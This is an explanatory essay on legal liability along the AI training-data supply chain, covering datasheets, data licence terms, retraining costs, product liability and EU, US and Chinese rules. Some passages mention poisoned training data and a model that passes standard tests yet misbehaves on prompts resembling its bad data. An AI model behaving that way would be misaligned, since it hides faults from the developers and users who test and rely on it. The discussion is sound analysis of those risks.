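Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. It is closer to testimony, and its author's commitments depend on the wording and on what the reader does next.

"The archive contains no post with a word on the attached list" is a statement of fact that anyone with the archive can check by searching it. "The archive is high-quality text" is an opinion, and usually too vague to prove false. "We will email customers about every correction" is a promise the broker can keep or break. OpenAI writes in its European summary that its measures against illegal content "may include" hash matching, which would be true even if it used none.

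In English and American law, a misrepresentation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract. If the broker falsely tells the developer that the archive covers health questions thoroughly, and the developer buys it for that reason, the developer may be able to undo the sale and perhaps claim damages. It matters whether the broker lied, was careless or made an honest mistake, but even an honest mistake can sometimes be enough to undo a contract. A true statement can also mislead. "We removed posts containing obscene words" is true of the archive, but most readers would take it to mean that nothing useful was removed.

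A statement becomes a contractual promise when it forms part of the deal, for instance because the sale contract incorporates the datasheet. Lawyers may then call it an express warranty. The research group has no contract of sale with people who download the archive for free, so its datasheet is much less likely to bind it in this way. If the broker copies the group's answers into its own brochure, they are more likely to bind the broker, which is then vouching for work it didn't do. The broker would be wiser to attach the original datasheet, name its author and add what it has checked itself.

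It also matters when the datasheet was written. Suppose it was accurate when the labelling firm wrote it, but the broker's employee later altered the ratings. The firm told the truth about the ratings it sold. If the broker discovers the tampering before its next sale, it can't keep handing out the old datasheet.

Gebru and colleagues originally included direct questions about regulatory compliance in the datasheet, but removed them on the advice of outside counsel. They substituted factual questions, such as whether anyone notified the people in the dataset, so that curators wouldn't have to make legal judgements. This protects curators, but it is probably better for readers as well. OpenAI's European summary instead gives a legal conclusion, that the company accesses third-party data "in compliance with applicable laws". Readers could start to judge that claim if they knew how the suppliers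 had obtained the data, but the statement alone gives them nothing to check.

### How a warning moves responsibility

A datasheet changes what its readers know, and so what they can be blamed for. Suppose the research group had attached its blocklist to the archive with a warning that posts about women's health were probably missing. If the broker passed this on and the developer trained a medical assistant on the archive anyway, without adding other sources or testing the result, the developer would bear most of the blame. If the broker dropped the warning, the broker would bear much of it instead. Either way, nobody could fairly accuse the group of hiding what its filter had done.

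This works only if the warning is specific enough to act on. A forty-page notice that the archive may be biased, incomplete, offensive or wrong would cover the missing posts, but the developer still would not know about them. A warning also cannot excuse everything. If the group wrote that the collection might contain photographs of child abuse, it would be admitting that it suspected this and published the collection anyway.

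A written answer is also evidence of what its author knew and when. The claim against Stability AI depends partly on when the company learned that its dataset contained abuse material, and a dated warning from a supplier would do much to establish that. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets can expose organisations to legal risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the research group to write as little as possible, and above all not to look for problems it would then have to record.

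A developer can discourage sellers from leaving out documentation by refusing to buy data without a datasheet, or by paying less for it. It can also treat a blank answer about cleaning as a sign that nobody checked. If it buys the data anyway, it can't later claim that it had no idea anything might be missing.

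## How sale contracts divide the risk

A developer that insists on a datasheet still has to agree with the seller on who pays if the datasheet is wrong. They settle this in the sale contract, which is usually a licence to use the data on certain conditions. If the broker offers the developer the forum archive and its ratings for $2 million, each clause they include or leave out moves some of the risk from one to the other.

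Negotiated contracts are nearly always confidential, but some sellers publish their standard terms. Defined.ai, a Seattle company that sells speech, text and image data, has posted a *Data License Agreement* (2022) that contains most of the usual clauses.

### What the seller promises

**Description.** Data is defective only if it falls short of what the seller agreed to supply. ICLRC (2025), a Russian legal research centre, proposed to a United Nations working group that a description could give the dataset's name, its fields, the number of records, the period it covers, and how someone checked its quality. For the archive this might be "twelve million English posts from one named forum, written since 2009, and 50,000 questions with two rated replies each". The description in Defined.ai's standard form is "Digital assets for training and/or testing" several kinds of model, though individual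 orders are presumably more specific. Without a specific description, almost any file would match, so the buyer bears the loss from almost any disappointment.

In a **warranty of rights**, the seller promises that it has the right to license the data and that training on it won't infringe anyone's rights. Without this promise, a developer sued by a copyright owner may have to bear the whole cost. *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (Lebowitz and Lewis, 2024) says that buyers typically ask for such warranties and that sellers can generally give them. There are exceptions, since a company that owns a video of a street may not own the music playing in the background.

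In Terms.Law's *AI Training Data Licensing*, the Californian lawyer Sergei Tokmakov adds two promises to the usual ones about ownership and infringement: that the seller collected the data lawfully, and that nobody in the data has used a legal right to opt out. He concedes that most sellers can't make the second promise without qualification, and would settle for a promise that the seller knows of no opt-outs. This weaker promise shifts a good deal of risk to the developer buying the data, who bears the loss if a forum member opted out but the message never reached the broker.

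A **warranty of content and quality** can promise that the data is accurate, complete, and free of known illegal images or tampering. If the seller makes no such promise, the buyer bears the loss from data that matches its description but is useless or harmful. Lebowitz and Lewis recommend that developers agree on measures of quality, test the data against them, and keep the right to reject some or all of it. The seller may want the right to correct or replace data that fails.

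A promise about content can also settle who pays for faults that nobody could have found. If the broker promises outright that nobody has altered the ratings, it breaks that promise even when a dishonest employee altered them in a way that every check missed. If it promises only that it took reasonable care, the developer bears that loss.

### What the seller takes back

An "as is" clause excludes promises that the law might otherwise add to the sale. Without the clause, the seller may be liable for poor data even if it never promised good data.

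vAIsual sold videos of people who had signed releases, and advertised the data as fully consented, according to Biometric Update's *vAIsual introduces consented biometric video series to dataset shop for AI training*. But in several of its licences, which appear in the contract database Law Insider, the company supplied its data "as is" and disclaimed any implied warranty against infringement. A buyer attracted by the signed releases therefore got no warranty that the data was free of other people's claims. The terms may no longer be in use, since datalicenses.pages.dev's *vAIsual* classes the company's profile as archived and gives May 2023 as its latest update.

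The chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) licenses a training dataset called Personas "as-is and with all faults", and disclaims warranties of title, non-infringement and fitness for a particular purpose. Defined.ai disclaims the same three warranties, along with any promise that the data is accurate, complete or free of harmful code. Yet Defined.ai requires customers to acknowledge that it owns all rights in the data, and it can end the licence of any customer who disputes this. These terms closely fit Nissenbaum's complaint about companies that claim ownership while disclaiming responsibility.

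On a marketplace, the terms may differ from one dataset to the next. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers of its data exchange to accept each data provider's terms.

### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to bear another party's losses from a named kind of claim. Without one, a developer that loses a copyright case has to pay the claimant and then try to recover the money from the broker by proving that the broker broke a warranty. If the broker gave no warranty either, the developer will probably bear the loss.

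Defined.ai indemnifies customers against claims that their permitted use of the data infringes American intellectual property rights or data protection rights. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the infringement arises from combining the data with software, equipment or other data that Defined.ai neither supplied nor authorised. Training nearly always involves all three, so a customer might have to argue about whether the combination caused the infringement. Tokmakov considers this kind of exception reasonable in principle but often too broad. He would limit it to infringements that would not have happened without the combination.

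A liability cap sets the most that a party can owe. Without one, the seller bears whatever losses the buyer can prove and the law allows, until the seller runs out of money. Defined.ai's cap is the total the customer has paid, and it applies despite anything else in the agreement. On a plain reading, the cap also limits the indemnity, so a customer that had paid $2 million and then lost a $50 million copyright case could recover at most $2 million.

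Liability caps can vary with the kind of claim. Common Paper's *Software License Agreement*, a free standard form, has a general cap based on the customer's fees and a higher cap for claims the parties select, such as those under an indemnity. A data contract could similarly reserve a higher cap for claims over hidden tampering or known illegal images.

### Audits, warnings and replacements

A buyer that can't examine the seller's records bears any loss it can't prove was the seller's fault. Defined.ai may audit its customers' records to check what they owe, but customers have no right to audit Defined.ai. They also may not try to discover where the data came from or how the company compiled it, and they need permission to show the data to outsiders. A developer that suspected tampering would therefore need Defined.ai's consent before asking an independent expert to examine the data.

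Tokmakov proposes instead that the seller deliver a provenance file with the data. The file records the sources, the dates and methods of collection, the filtering, and known problems. He expects sellers to resist, and suggests they provide a summary at sale and the full record if someone makes a claim. The full record would help the developer defend itself in court, but would come too late to help it decide whether to train on the data.

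A notice clause can require the seller to warn customers when it discovers a fault. Without such a clause, a customer may spend months building on data the seller already knows is bad, and bear the cost. Defined.ai's customers must promptly report legal claims if they want the indemnity, but the company accepts no general duty to warn them about defects.

A replacement clause lets the buyer get corrected data instead of having to sue. Without one, the buyer has only the remedies available under general law. Defined.ai and vAIsual both offer to replace data that infringes someone's rights, but not data that is wrong or harmful. If vAIsual couldn't replace infringing data, it would refund the licence fee, according to terms also collected by Law Insider. Defined.ai can end the licence in the same situation, and its terms don't entitle the customer to a refund when a licence ends.

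### Defined.ai's promise and its terms

In February 2025 Defined.ai published an interview with two of its staff, *The Hidden Dangers of Open-Source Data* (Payne, Turner and Villax, 2025). They warned that the non-profit behind Common Crawl offers no guarantees about its data. They also said that authors who objected to the use of their books in the Pile, a free dataset, sued Anthropic, which had trained on it, rather than the curators. Defined.ai, they said, would by contrast "take (legal) responsibility for verifying the content" at every level of the supply chain.

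A customer who accepts the standard terms gets much less than that. Defined.ai doesn't promise that the data is accurate or complete, and it offers to cover only claims about intellectual property and data protection. If its staff failed to verify a batch of medical advice that turned out to be dangerous, the terms wouldn't clearly require it to pay. The customer couldn't easily rely on the interview either, because the agreement replaces all earlier "representations and warranties". Courts are reluctant to let such a clause protect a seller that lied, but the interview was probably salesmanship rather than a lie.

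The company could reply that it promised to check the data, not to catch every problem, and that its indemnity is a form of legal responsibility. It may also agree to stronger terms with large customers. Still, a customer with only the standard terms has about the same recourse over the data's content as someone who downloads Common Crawl for free.

### Whether sellers stand behind rights more than content

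Lawyers who advise on these contracts pay far more attention to rights than to what the data contains. All four of Tokmakov's minimum warranties concern rights or lawful collection. *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, a guide from the law firm Sidley, recommends warranties that the seller has the right to license the data and that using it won't infringe intellectual property. The firm calls indemnities for infringement increasingly standard in well-negotiated agreements, but doesn't recommend any warranty about the data's contents. Lebowitz and Lewis write that buyers typically seek warranties of rights, but describe quality only as something developers "should seek".

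The published terms of Defined.ai, vAIsual and NVIDIA all disclaim warranties of both rights and content. Defined.ai and vAIsual still provide some remedy if a third party claims infringement, but neither provides one for bad content.

There are good reasons to treat rights and quality differently. A seller ought to know whether it has the rights to the data, and a buyer can't find this out by reading the records. Quality is harder to promise because it depends partly on how the buyer plans to use the data. Copyright suits have also shown how expensive missing rights can be, while no public case shows a developer recovering its losses from a seller of biased data.

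The evidence is limited, though. Three sets of standard terms can't represent a whole market, especially when one seller appears to be inactive and another mainly sells chips. The lawyers' guides recommend terms but don't show how often clients get them. A customer as large as Google may also obtain unpublished promises about content.

### When the contract is silent

If the broker and the developer agreed only on a description and a price, national law would supply the remaining terms, which differ by country.

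Almost every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which adds implied warranties to sales of goods. Goods from a professional seller must suit their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the goods must suit that purpose too. The seller normally also promises to transfer valid ownership.

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers goods, which are movable things, and a file that a customer downloads under a licence may not count. Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, so a dataset on a disk might qualify. It is less certain that they would treat twelve million posts sent over the internet the same way. Many disputes never reach this question, because an "as is" clause normally removes the implied warranties of quality.

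German sales law covers more than physical goods, so a permanent transfer of the archive for a single price would probably be a sale. If the data was defective, the developer could demand that the broker correct or replace it and, failing that, reduce the price or withdraw from the contract. The developer could also claim damages if the broker was at fault, which German law presumes until the seller disproves it.

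A licence for a fixed period looks more like a lease than a sale. A German lessor has to keep the leased item in working order throughout the lease, and is liable even without fault for defects that existed at the time of contract. If someone had secretly altered the archive before the deal, a blameless broker might owe damages as a lessor but not as a seller.

Companies can try to exclude strict liability for defects that existed at the outset, as the German optics company ZEISS (2024) does in its terms for software that trains AI models. A data seller could copy the clause, though German courts review standard terms even between businesses and sometimes strike out broad exclusions.

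The American Law Institute and the European Law Institute have tried to write rules designed for data in their *Principles for a Data Economy* (ALI/ELI, 2023), which both adopted in 2021. The Principles distinguish five kinds of contract for supplying or sharing data. A contract is for transfer if the developer receives its own copy of the archive, and for simple access if the developer works on a copy in the broker's system. The other three kinds cover the use of a device that generates data, bare permission to access data, and pooling. The Principles treat missing explanatory material, such as a key to the codes in the ratings file, as a matter of whether the data is up to standard.

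The European Law Institute's *ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* describes its principles as a basis for voluntary model agreements and as guidance for courts and legislators. Courts do not have to follow them, so they would help a developer whose contract does not address the issue only if the judge found them persuasive.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has used the Principles in writing rules that countries could enact. Under its *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026), data must match the agreed quantity, quality and description. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the data must also be as good as the buyer could reasonably expect, match any sample, and suit any purpose the buyer disclosed if the buyer reasonably relied on the seller's judgement. In an explanatory note, UNCITRAL says that a preview counts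 as a sample. A broker that showed the developer a thousand careful posts and delivered mostly spam would therefore have broken the rule on samples.

The delegates had not agreed on several points that matter for training data. Some wanted to drop the rule about the buyer's purpose, arguing that businesses don't trade data as they trade goods. Another proposal would hold sellers to statements they made before the contract, which might cover promises like Defined.ai's. A third would release the seller from liability for any fault the buyer knew about, or couldn't have been unaware of, when it signed. Under that proposal, a specific warning in a datasheet would shift the loss to the developer.

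*UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts*, from the Austrian law firm at eh.at, predicts that providers of training data will find it harder to describe quality vaguely. That may be too optimistic, since the parties can opt out of the additional standards, probably with an "as is" clause. The rules were still a draft in August 2026, when UNCITRAL was preparing for another round of talks.

### Why deletion doesn't repair a trained model

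Replacing bad data solves the problem only if the buyer hasn't yet trained a model on it. UNCITRAL's delegates have observed that bad data is easy to put right, because the seller can send a corrected copy and the buyer can erase the old one, but erasing the data doesn't undo the training. Sidley points out that a trained model generally keeps working after the developer loses access to its training data. This helps the developer when a licence expires, but it also means that a model trained on bad data keeps what it learned from it.

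Defined.ai's staff said in their interview that the only guaranteed way to remove something from a model is to return to an earlier version. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the cost depends on when the bad data went in. If the developer used the altered ratings only in preference tuning, it can return to the copy saved just before that step and retrain from there. If it mixed the archive into pretraining from the first day, every saved copy was trained on it, and the developer has to start again. If pretraining costs $30 million and the archive went in only for the last tenth, repeating that part would cost about $3 million. A developer can therefore limit its risk by adding less-trusted data late in training.

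More training on clean data is cheaper and may weaken the fault, but the developer then has to show that the fault is gone. Experiments on diluted insecure code showed that a model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

Deletion clauses in data licences protect the seller from unpaid copying but don't help a customer whose model is faulty. When a Defined.ai licence ends, for example, the customer must destroy or return its copies and certify that it has done so. Under UNCITRAL's draft, a buyer that has to return data can erase it instead, but the draft leaves the other consequences of bad data to national law. A developer that wants the broker to pay for retraining should have that written into the contract.

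### A $2 million dataset and a $30 million retraining bill

In this invented case, the developer pays $2 million for the archive and uses it throughout pretraining. It then learns that one of the broker's employees altered thousands of posts before the sale. The archive is worthless to the developer, and retraining without it costs $30 million, so the total loss is $32 million.

| Terms of the sale | Broker pays | Developer bears |
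|---|---|---|
| "As is", with a cap equal to the price | $0 | $32 million |
| A warranty that nobody altered the posts, with a cap equal to the price | $2 million | $30 million |
| The same warranty, with retraining costs covered and a cap of ten times the price | $20 million | $12 million |

Under the "as is" terms, the broker made no promise about the posts, so it has broken none. It keeps the $2 million, and the cap has no effect.

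Under the terms with the warranty and the lower cap, the broker has clearly broken its promise, but refunding the price uses up the cap. Raising the cap alone might not help, because sellers commonly exclude indirect losses. The broker could argue that retraining is an indirect loss, since it resulted from what the developer did with the data. Defined.ai also excludes replacement costs and lost profits. The most generous terms in the table therefore explicitly let the developer recover retraining costs.

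The terms also affect how careful the broker is. Say that this kind of tampering has a 1% chance of happening, and that for $50,000 the broker could have a second person approve every change, which would cut the chance to 0.1%. The expected loss to both companies together would fall from $320,000 to $32,000, so the check is well worth its cost. But the broker compares the cost with its own expected payments:

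- Under the "as is" terms, the check saves the broker nothing.
- With the lower cap, its expected payment falls from $20,000 to $2,000, a saving of $18,000.
- With the higher cap, its expected payment falls from $200,000 to $20,000, a saving of $180,000.

Only the last is more than $50,000. This leaves out the broker's reputation, which might be reason enough to pay for the check if customers would hear about the tampering, though in a confidential market they might not.

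The higher cap is worth less if the broker can't pay it. The broker sold the same archive to three customers, so one dishonest employee could cost it $60 million. If it has $5 million and no insurance, the three customers will share at most $5 million, whatever the caps in their contracts. Insurance would probably be expensive, because every customer could claim at once. The developer should therefore check whether the broker can pay before agreeing to a higher price for a higher cap.

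### Writing "free of bias" so that someone can test it

The warranty against tampering was easy to write because either someone altered the posts or nobody did. A promise that the archive is "free of bias" would mostly lead to disputes, so the parties would do better to agree on something a third person could count.

The archive holds twelve million of the forty million crawled posts, so the research group's filters kept 30% overall. The contract could list twenty health subjects and require that the filters kept at least 24% of the posts on each, which is 0.8 times the overall rate. If the crawled copy had 20,000 posts about pain after childbirth and the archive has 1,200 of them, the filters kept 6%, or 0.2 times the overall rate, and the archive fails the requirement.

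This test needs the discarded posts, so the contract must give someone access to them. If the broker can't arrange that, it has no basis for the promise, and the developer finds this out before paying. The contract should also state who decides whether a post is about childbirth, since word searches and human readers will classify some posts differently.

A test of the ratings could show raters the same question and the same two replies, changing only the age of the person asking. The labelling firm might promise that the share of raters who prefer the harsher reply will differ by no more than 3 percentage points between the two ages. The promise also needs to state the number of ratings, because a small test can exceed that limit by chance. If opinion is about evenly split and age makes no difference, 1,000 ratings for each age will still produce a gap of more than 3 points nearly one time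 in five. With 10,000 for each age, that would almost never happen.

The broker can't sensibly promise how the developer's finished model will behave, because that depends on the rest of its training. The broker could instead promise a result on a reference model. The parties would choose an open model, train it on the data with agreed settings, and count its bad answers to agreed questions. Either party could repeat the test if they disagreed about the result. But a seller who knew every question could adjust the data to pass, so an independent tester should keep some of the questions secret.

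These tests cover only the subjects and groups that the parties thought to list. The developer knows most about who will use its model, so it should propose the list and is responsible for what it leaves off. It should also insist on running the tests before training starts and on the right to reject the archive if it fails them. The most the developer can lose on the data then is the $2 million price, and the broker can still fix the problem by sending a better copy.

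## What injured outsiders can claim, and from whom

The broker and the developer can agree that the forum archive comes "as is" and that neither will owe the other more than $2 million. But a contract normally creates rights and duties only for those who make it, so the cap doesn't limit claims by the customer who needed surgery because the insurer's helpline dismissed her pain. For the same reason, she usually can't enforce the broker's promises. She needs a right that the law gives her regardless of what the companies agreed.

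For much of the nineteenth century, English and American courts generally held that a manufacturer owed care only to its own buyer. The New York Court of Appeals abandoned that rule in 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick owed MacPherson care anyway, because a badly made car would foreseeably injure people and a reasonable inspection would have found the bad wood. A dataset seller is in much the same position as the wheel's maker. Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could have sued that company, and noted that a bad part often does harm only if the maker of the finished product also fails to inspect it.

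### From harm to defendant

The helpline's customer generally has to show that she suffered a kind of harm the law covers, that a fault or defect caused it, and that the law makes this defendant liable for it.

Her injury was physical, and nearly every legal system compensates people for that. The callers whom the poisoned helpline steered into expensive loans lost only money, and negligence law often doesn't cover such losses when the claimant had no contract with the defendant. They would do better claiming for fraud or under consumer law. A forum member whose abortion story the broker sold would claim under privacy law, and a rejected job applicant under discrimination law.

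To claim negligence, the injured person must identify careless conduct, such as the research group's failure to read any of the posts it discarded. She can't see the archive, so she may not know what to allege. In a strict product liability claim, she can instead point to the helpline's answer and argue that a safe product would not have given it.

Proving causation is much harder against a dataset seller than against the insurer or the developer. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a better answer would have sent the patient to a doctor in time to avoid surgery. That is enough where the law requires only that the link be more likely than not. Against the seller, she must also show that the gap in the archive produced the bad answer. If the chance of that is 60%, and the two links are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and she loses. Judges seldom multiply percentages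 like this, but each extra link gives the defence another point to dispute. The most direct test would be to restore the missing posts, retrain the model and ask the question again, but nobody will pay for that in one patient's case.

Even with that proof, she would have to persuade a court that the broker owed her anything. The victims suing xAI and Stability AI over child abuse images have named model developers as defendants, but no data suppliers.

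### What changes in Europe on 9 December

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It imposes strict liability, but the customer must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link. The published text covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but a later correction changed the date to 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A model released before then stays under the old law unless its maker changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

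Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the preamble expressly includes AI systems. The insurer is probably a manufacturer of the helpline, because the term includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The developer's model is software, so it is both a product and a component of the helpline. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either manufacturer.

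A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A notice that the helpline's answers may be wrong wouldn't prevent liability, since the Directive's preamble rules out avoiding it by listing every conceivable side effect.

The rules on evidence may help an injured outsider most. Once she makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can still rebut these presumptions.

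The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, so the borrowers, the forum member and the job applicant have no claim under the new law.

It also lets a developer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the developer's own ignorance is not enough. A developer that bought answers poisoned like those in Draganov and colleagues' experiments might use this defence, though it would have to show that testing the finished model wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Member states may exclude the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will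 continue to do so. If the product is defective, the attacker's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the developer's liability as manufacturer.

Developers may also argue that a chatbot's answer is only information. In its *Krone* judgment of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* expects that AI companies might rely on this judgment, but notes that the newspaper case was much simpler. Unlike the newspaper, the helpline is software that produced the advice itself. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the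 ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. That favours the customer, though no court has yet applied it to a chatbot's medical advice.

### Is a training dataset a component?

If the archive is a component of the model, the customer may also have a claim against the broker. The Directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects with it. The definition includes raw materials and "related services", digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

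The best argument for including datasets is that a component doesn't always have to be a product. Under the preamble, it has to be one only if someone added it outside the main manufacturer's control. The developer chose to train on the archive, so the broker can't win simply by pointing out that information isn't a product. The Directive also lists the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service. The explanatory notes to the German bill, published by the Bundestag, describe a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. In that example, the car's maker and the service's provider are both liable if the maker agreed to the connection. A company can therefore be liable for a component that consists largely of information.

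However, the preamble says that product liability shouldn't apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. It makes an exception for files that direct a machine to make an object, such as designs for 3D printers, but not for training data. If training a model on an e-book made the book a component, its publisher could be strictly liable for its content after all.

It is also doubtful that a developer integrates a dataset into a model. A trained model keeps working without its training data, whereas a navigation system without traffic data can't warn of a jam. The archive is arguably more like a mould, which shapes a part but stays in the factory. The customer could reply that models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, so part of the archive ends up in the product. That would help her if the helpline had recited a harmful post, but her complaint is mostly about posts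 missing from the archive.

The argument against treating the archive as a component seems stronger, but it would be much weaker for a medical database that the helpline searches during each call. A broker that supplied such a database by subscription, with the insurer's agreement, would look much like the provider of traffic data.

Even if a court accepted that datasets are components, the broker could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the model's design or the developer's instructions. The research group probably wouldn't be liable either way, because it gave the archive away for research. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market, and placing a product on the market requires a commercial activity.

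The developer is liable for its own defective model however courts answer this question. The answer matters most to the customer if the developer is bankrupt. If the developer is solvent but outside the EU, the customer may be able to claim from its importer or authorised representative.

### Which countries have adopted the Directive

The Directive requires each member state to change its law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve more had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along in parliament. Seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

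Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is running late. Its consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Other countries may have finished during the autumn, so four is a minimum.

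A country's delay in implementing the Directive matters to an injured person because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. If the helpline's customer lived in Austria, she couldn't sue the insurer under the Directive until Austria had put it into national law. An Austrian court would have to read existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allowed. If that wasn't enough, she might be able to seek compensation from the Austrian state for acting late.

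The EU had planned a second law, for claims based on fault, that would have made it easier to get evidence about risky AI systems and prove causation. The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it was withdrawing the plan, according to IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software*. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that nothing has replaced it. A broker that isn't a component maker is therefore still subject mainly to each country's ordinary negligence law. Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the plan, but von der Leyen's centrist allies disagree about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Brando Benifei, who supports reviving it, discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain in an interview (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

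### The American rule for component suppliers

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law and varies considerably. Courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which summarises the case law as rules. Its rule on components makes a supplier liable in two situations:

- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
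- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A company that sells a sound part and takes no further role isn't liable when the buyer uses it badly. The reasoning is that the buyer knows what it is building, and that liability would force the supplier to study every customer's design.

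A claimant who relies on this rule must first persuade the court that a dataset is a product. Courts generally refuse to treat the ideas in a book as a product, although some have treated aeronautical charts as products. Courts are still divided over software, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in an article on AI vendors.

Negligence avoids that problem because it doesn't require a product. The claimant must show that the supplier owed her a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused her harm. IAPP describes signs that courts are becoming more willing to find such duties. After hackers stole data about Marriott hotel guests, a federal judge found that Accenture, which ran Marriott's information technology, had its own duty of care to the guests. Accenture's long and close involvement in Marriott's security systems was a major factor in that decision.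 In a separate case in 2019, a federal court rejected a tenant-screening company's argument that housing discrimination law couldn't apply to it because landlords chose the screening criteria. Both were early rulings on whether a claim could go forward, and both concerned vendors much closer to the eventual harm than a typical data broker.

### Made to order and off the shelf

The American rules could treat the labelling firm and the broker very differently. Suppose the developer orders 50,000 rated medical answers from the firm to train a helpline model, and a caller is injured because the model learned to dismiss serious symptoms.

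If the firm's raters ignored sensible instructions and marked dangerous answers as better, the dataset was defective in itself, assuming it counts as a product. If the ratings were sound but the firm's engineers helped choose the training method that made the model dangerous, the firm may have substantially participated in the model's design. A negligence claim would also be fairly strong in either case, because the firm knew that sick people would rely on the model's answers.

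The firm has a better defence if the developer wrote the instruction to prefer definite answers and the firm only followed it. IAPP describes a "contract specification" defence for vendors whose product was defective because of what the client specified, and advises them to document those specifications. The defence usually fails if the danger was so obvious that a competent supplier would have refused the work or warned the client. For example, a supplier should see the danger in an instruction to prefer definite answers about chest pain, but might not see it if the instruction were about investments.

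The broker had the archive ready before the developer asked for it and had no part in designing the model. The Restatement explains that sand, as a raw material, can't have a defective design, and that a builder who chooses the wrong sand is responsible for that choice. But a supplier can be liable for contaminated sand. By analogy, the missing childbirth posts seem to reflect a poor choice of material by the developer, who should have known that the archive wasn't a medical textbook. The posts that the broker's employee secretly altered look like contamination, for which the broker could be liable.

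The analogy is imperfect because a builder can see what kind of sand it has bought, while the developer couldn't see what the blocklist had removed. If the broker knew about the gap and said nothing, a negligence claim for failure to warn would be more promising. The broker would have had to warn the developer, since the broker had no way to reach the insurer's customers. The broker could also point to any changes the developer later made to the archive. IAPP notes that a vendor is less likely to be liable if its client substantially modified the software, and filtering and reweighting the archive might count as the same kind of modification.

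### Duties to check data before anyone is hurt

Some laws regulate training data before anyone is injured. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include tools for recruiting staff but probably not a general insurance helpline. The data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must record where the data came from, look for bias that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and deal with gaps in the data.

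The Article 10 duty falls on the provider even if it bought the data. A company that trains a hiring tool on the broker's 300,000 old job applications can't meet that duty by showing that the broker called the applications representative. This rule resembles the purpose standard for bias.

Article 25 requires a company that supplies components, tools, services or processes for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. The Act's preamble mentions suppliers who contribute to training a model, which suggests that a labelling firm is covered. It is less clear whether the duty covers an ordinary sale of a finished dataset, for much the same reasons as under the Product Liability Directive. The duty does not apply to suppliers who publicly release tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free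 and open-source licence, so the research group would probably be exempt. Article 25 also makes a deployer responsible as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies the system.

Articles 10 and 25 of the EU AI Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 Chambers described the negotiations as unfinished. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that enforcement and new transparency rules began on 2 August, but that date alone doesn't establish that the two articles already bind a developer.

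China addresses purchased data more directly. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. A company that uses a commercial dataset must have a valid contract for it and must review the data, the seller's assurances and the supporting documents. The company should not use the dataset if the seller can't provide assurances, backed by evidence, about the data's source, quality and security. A national standard built on these requirements took effect in November 2025. Such standards are formally recommendations, but they guide the safety assessments that companies make before registering a service with the authorities.

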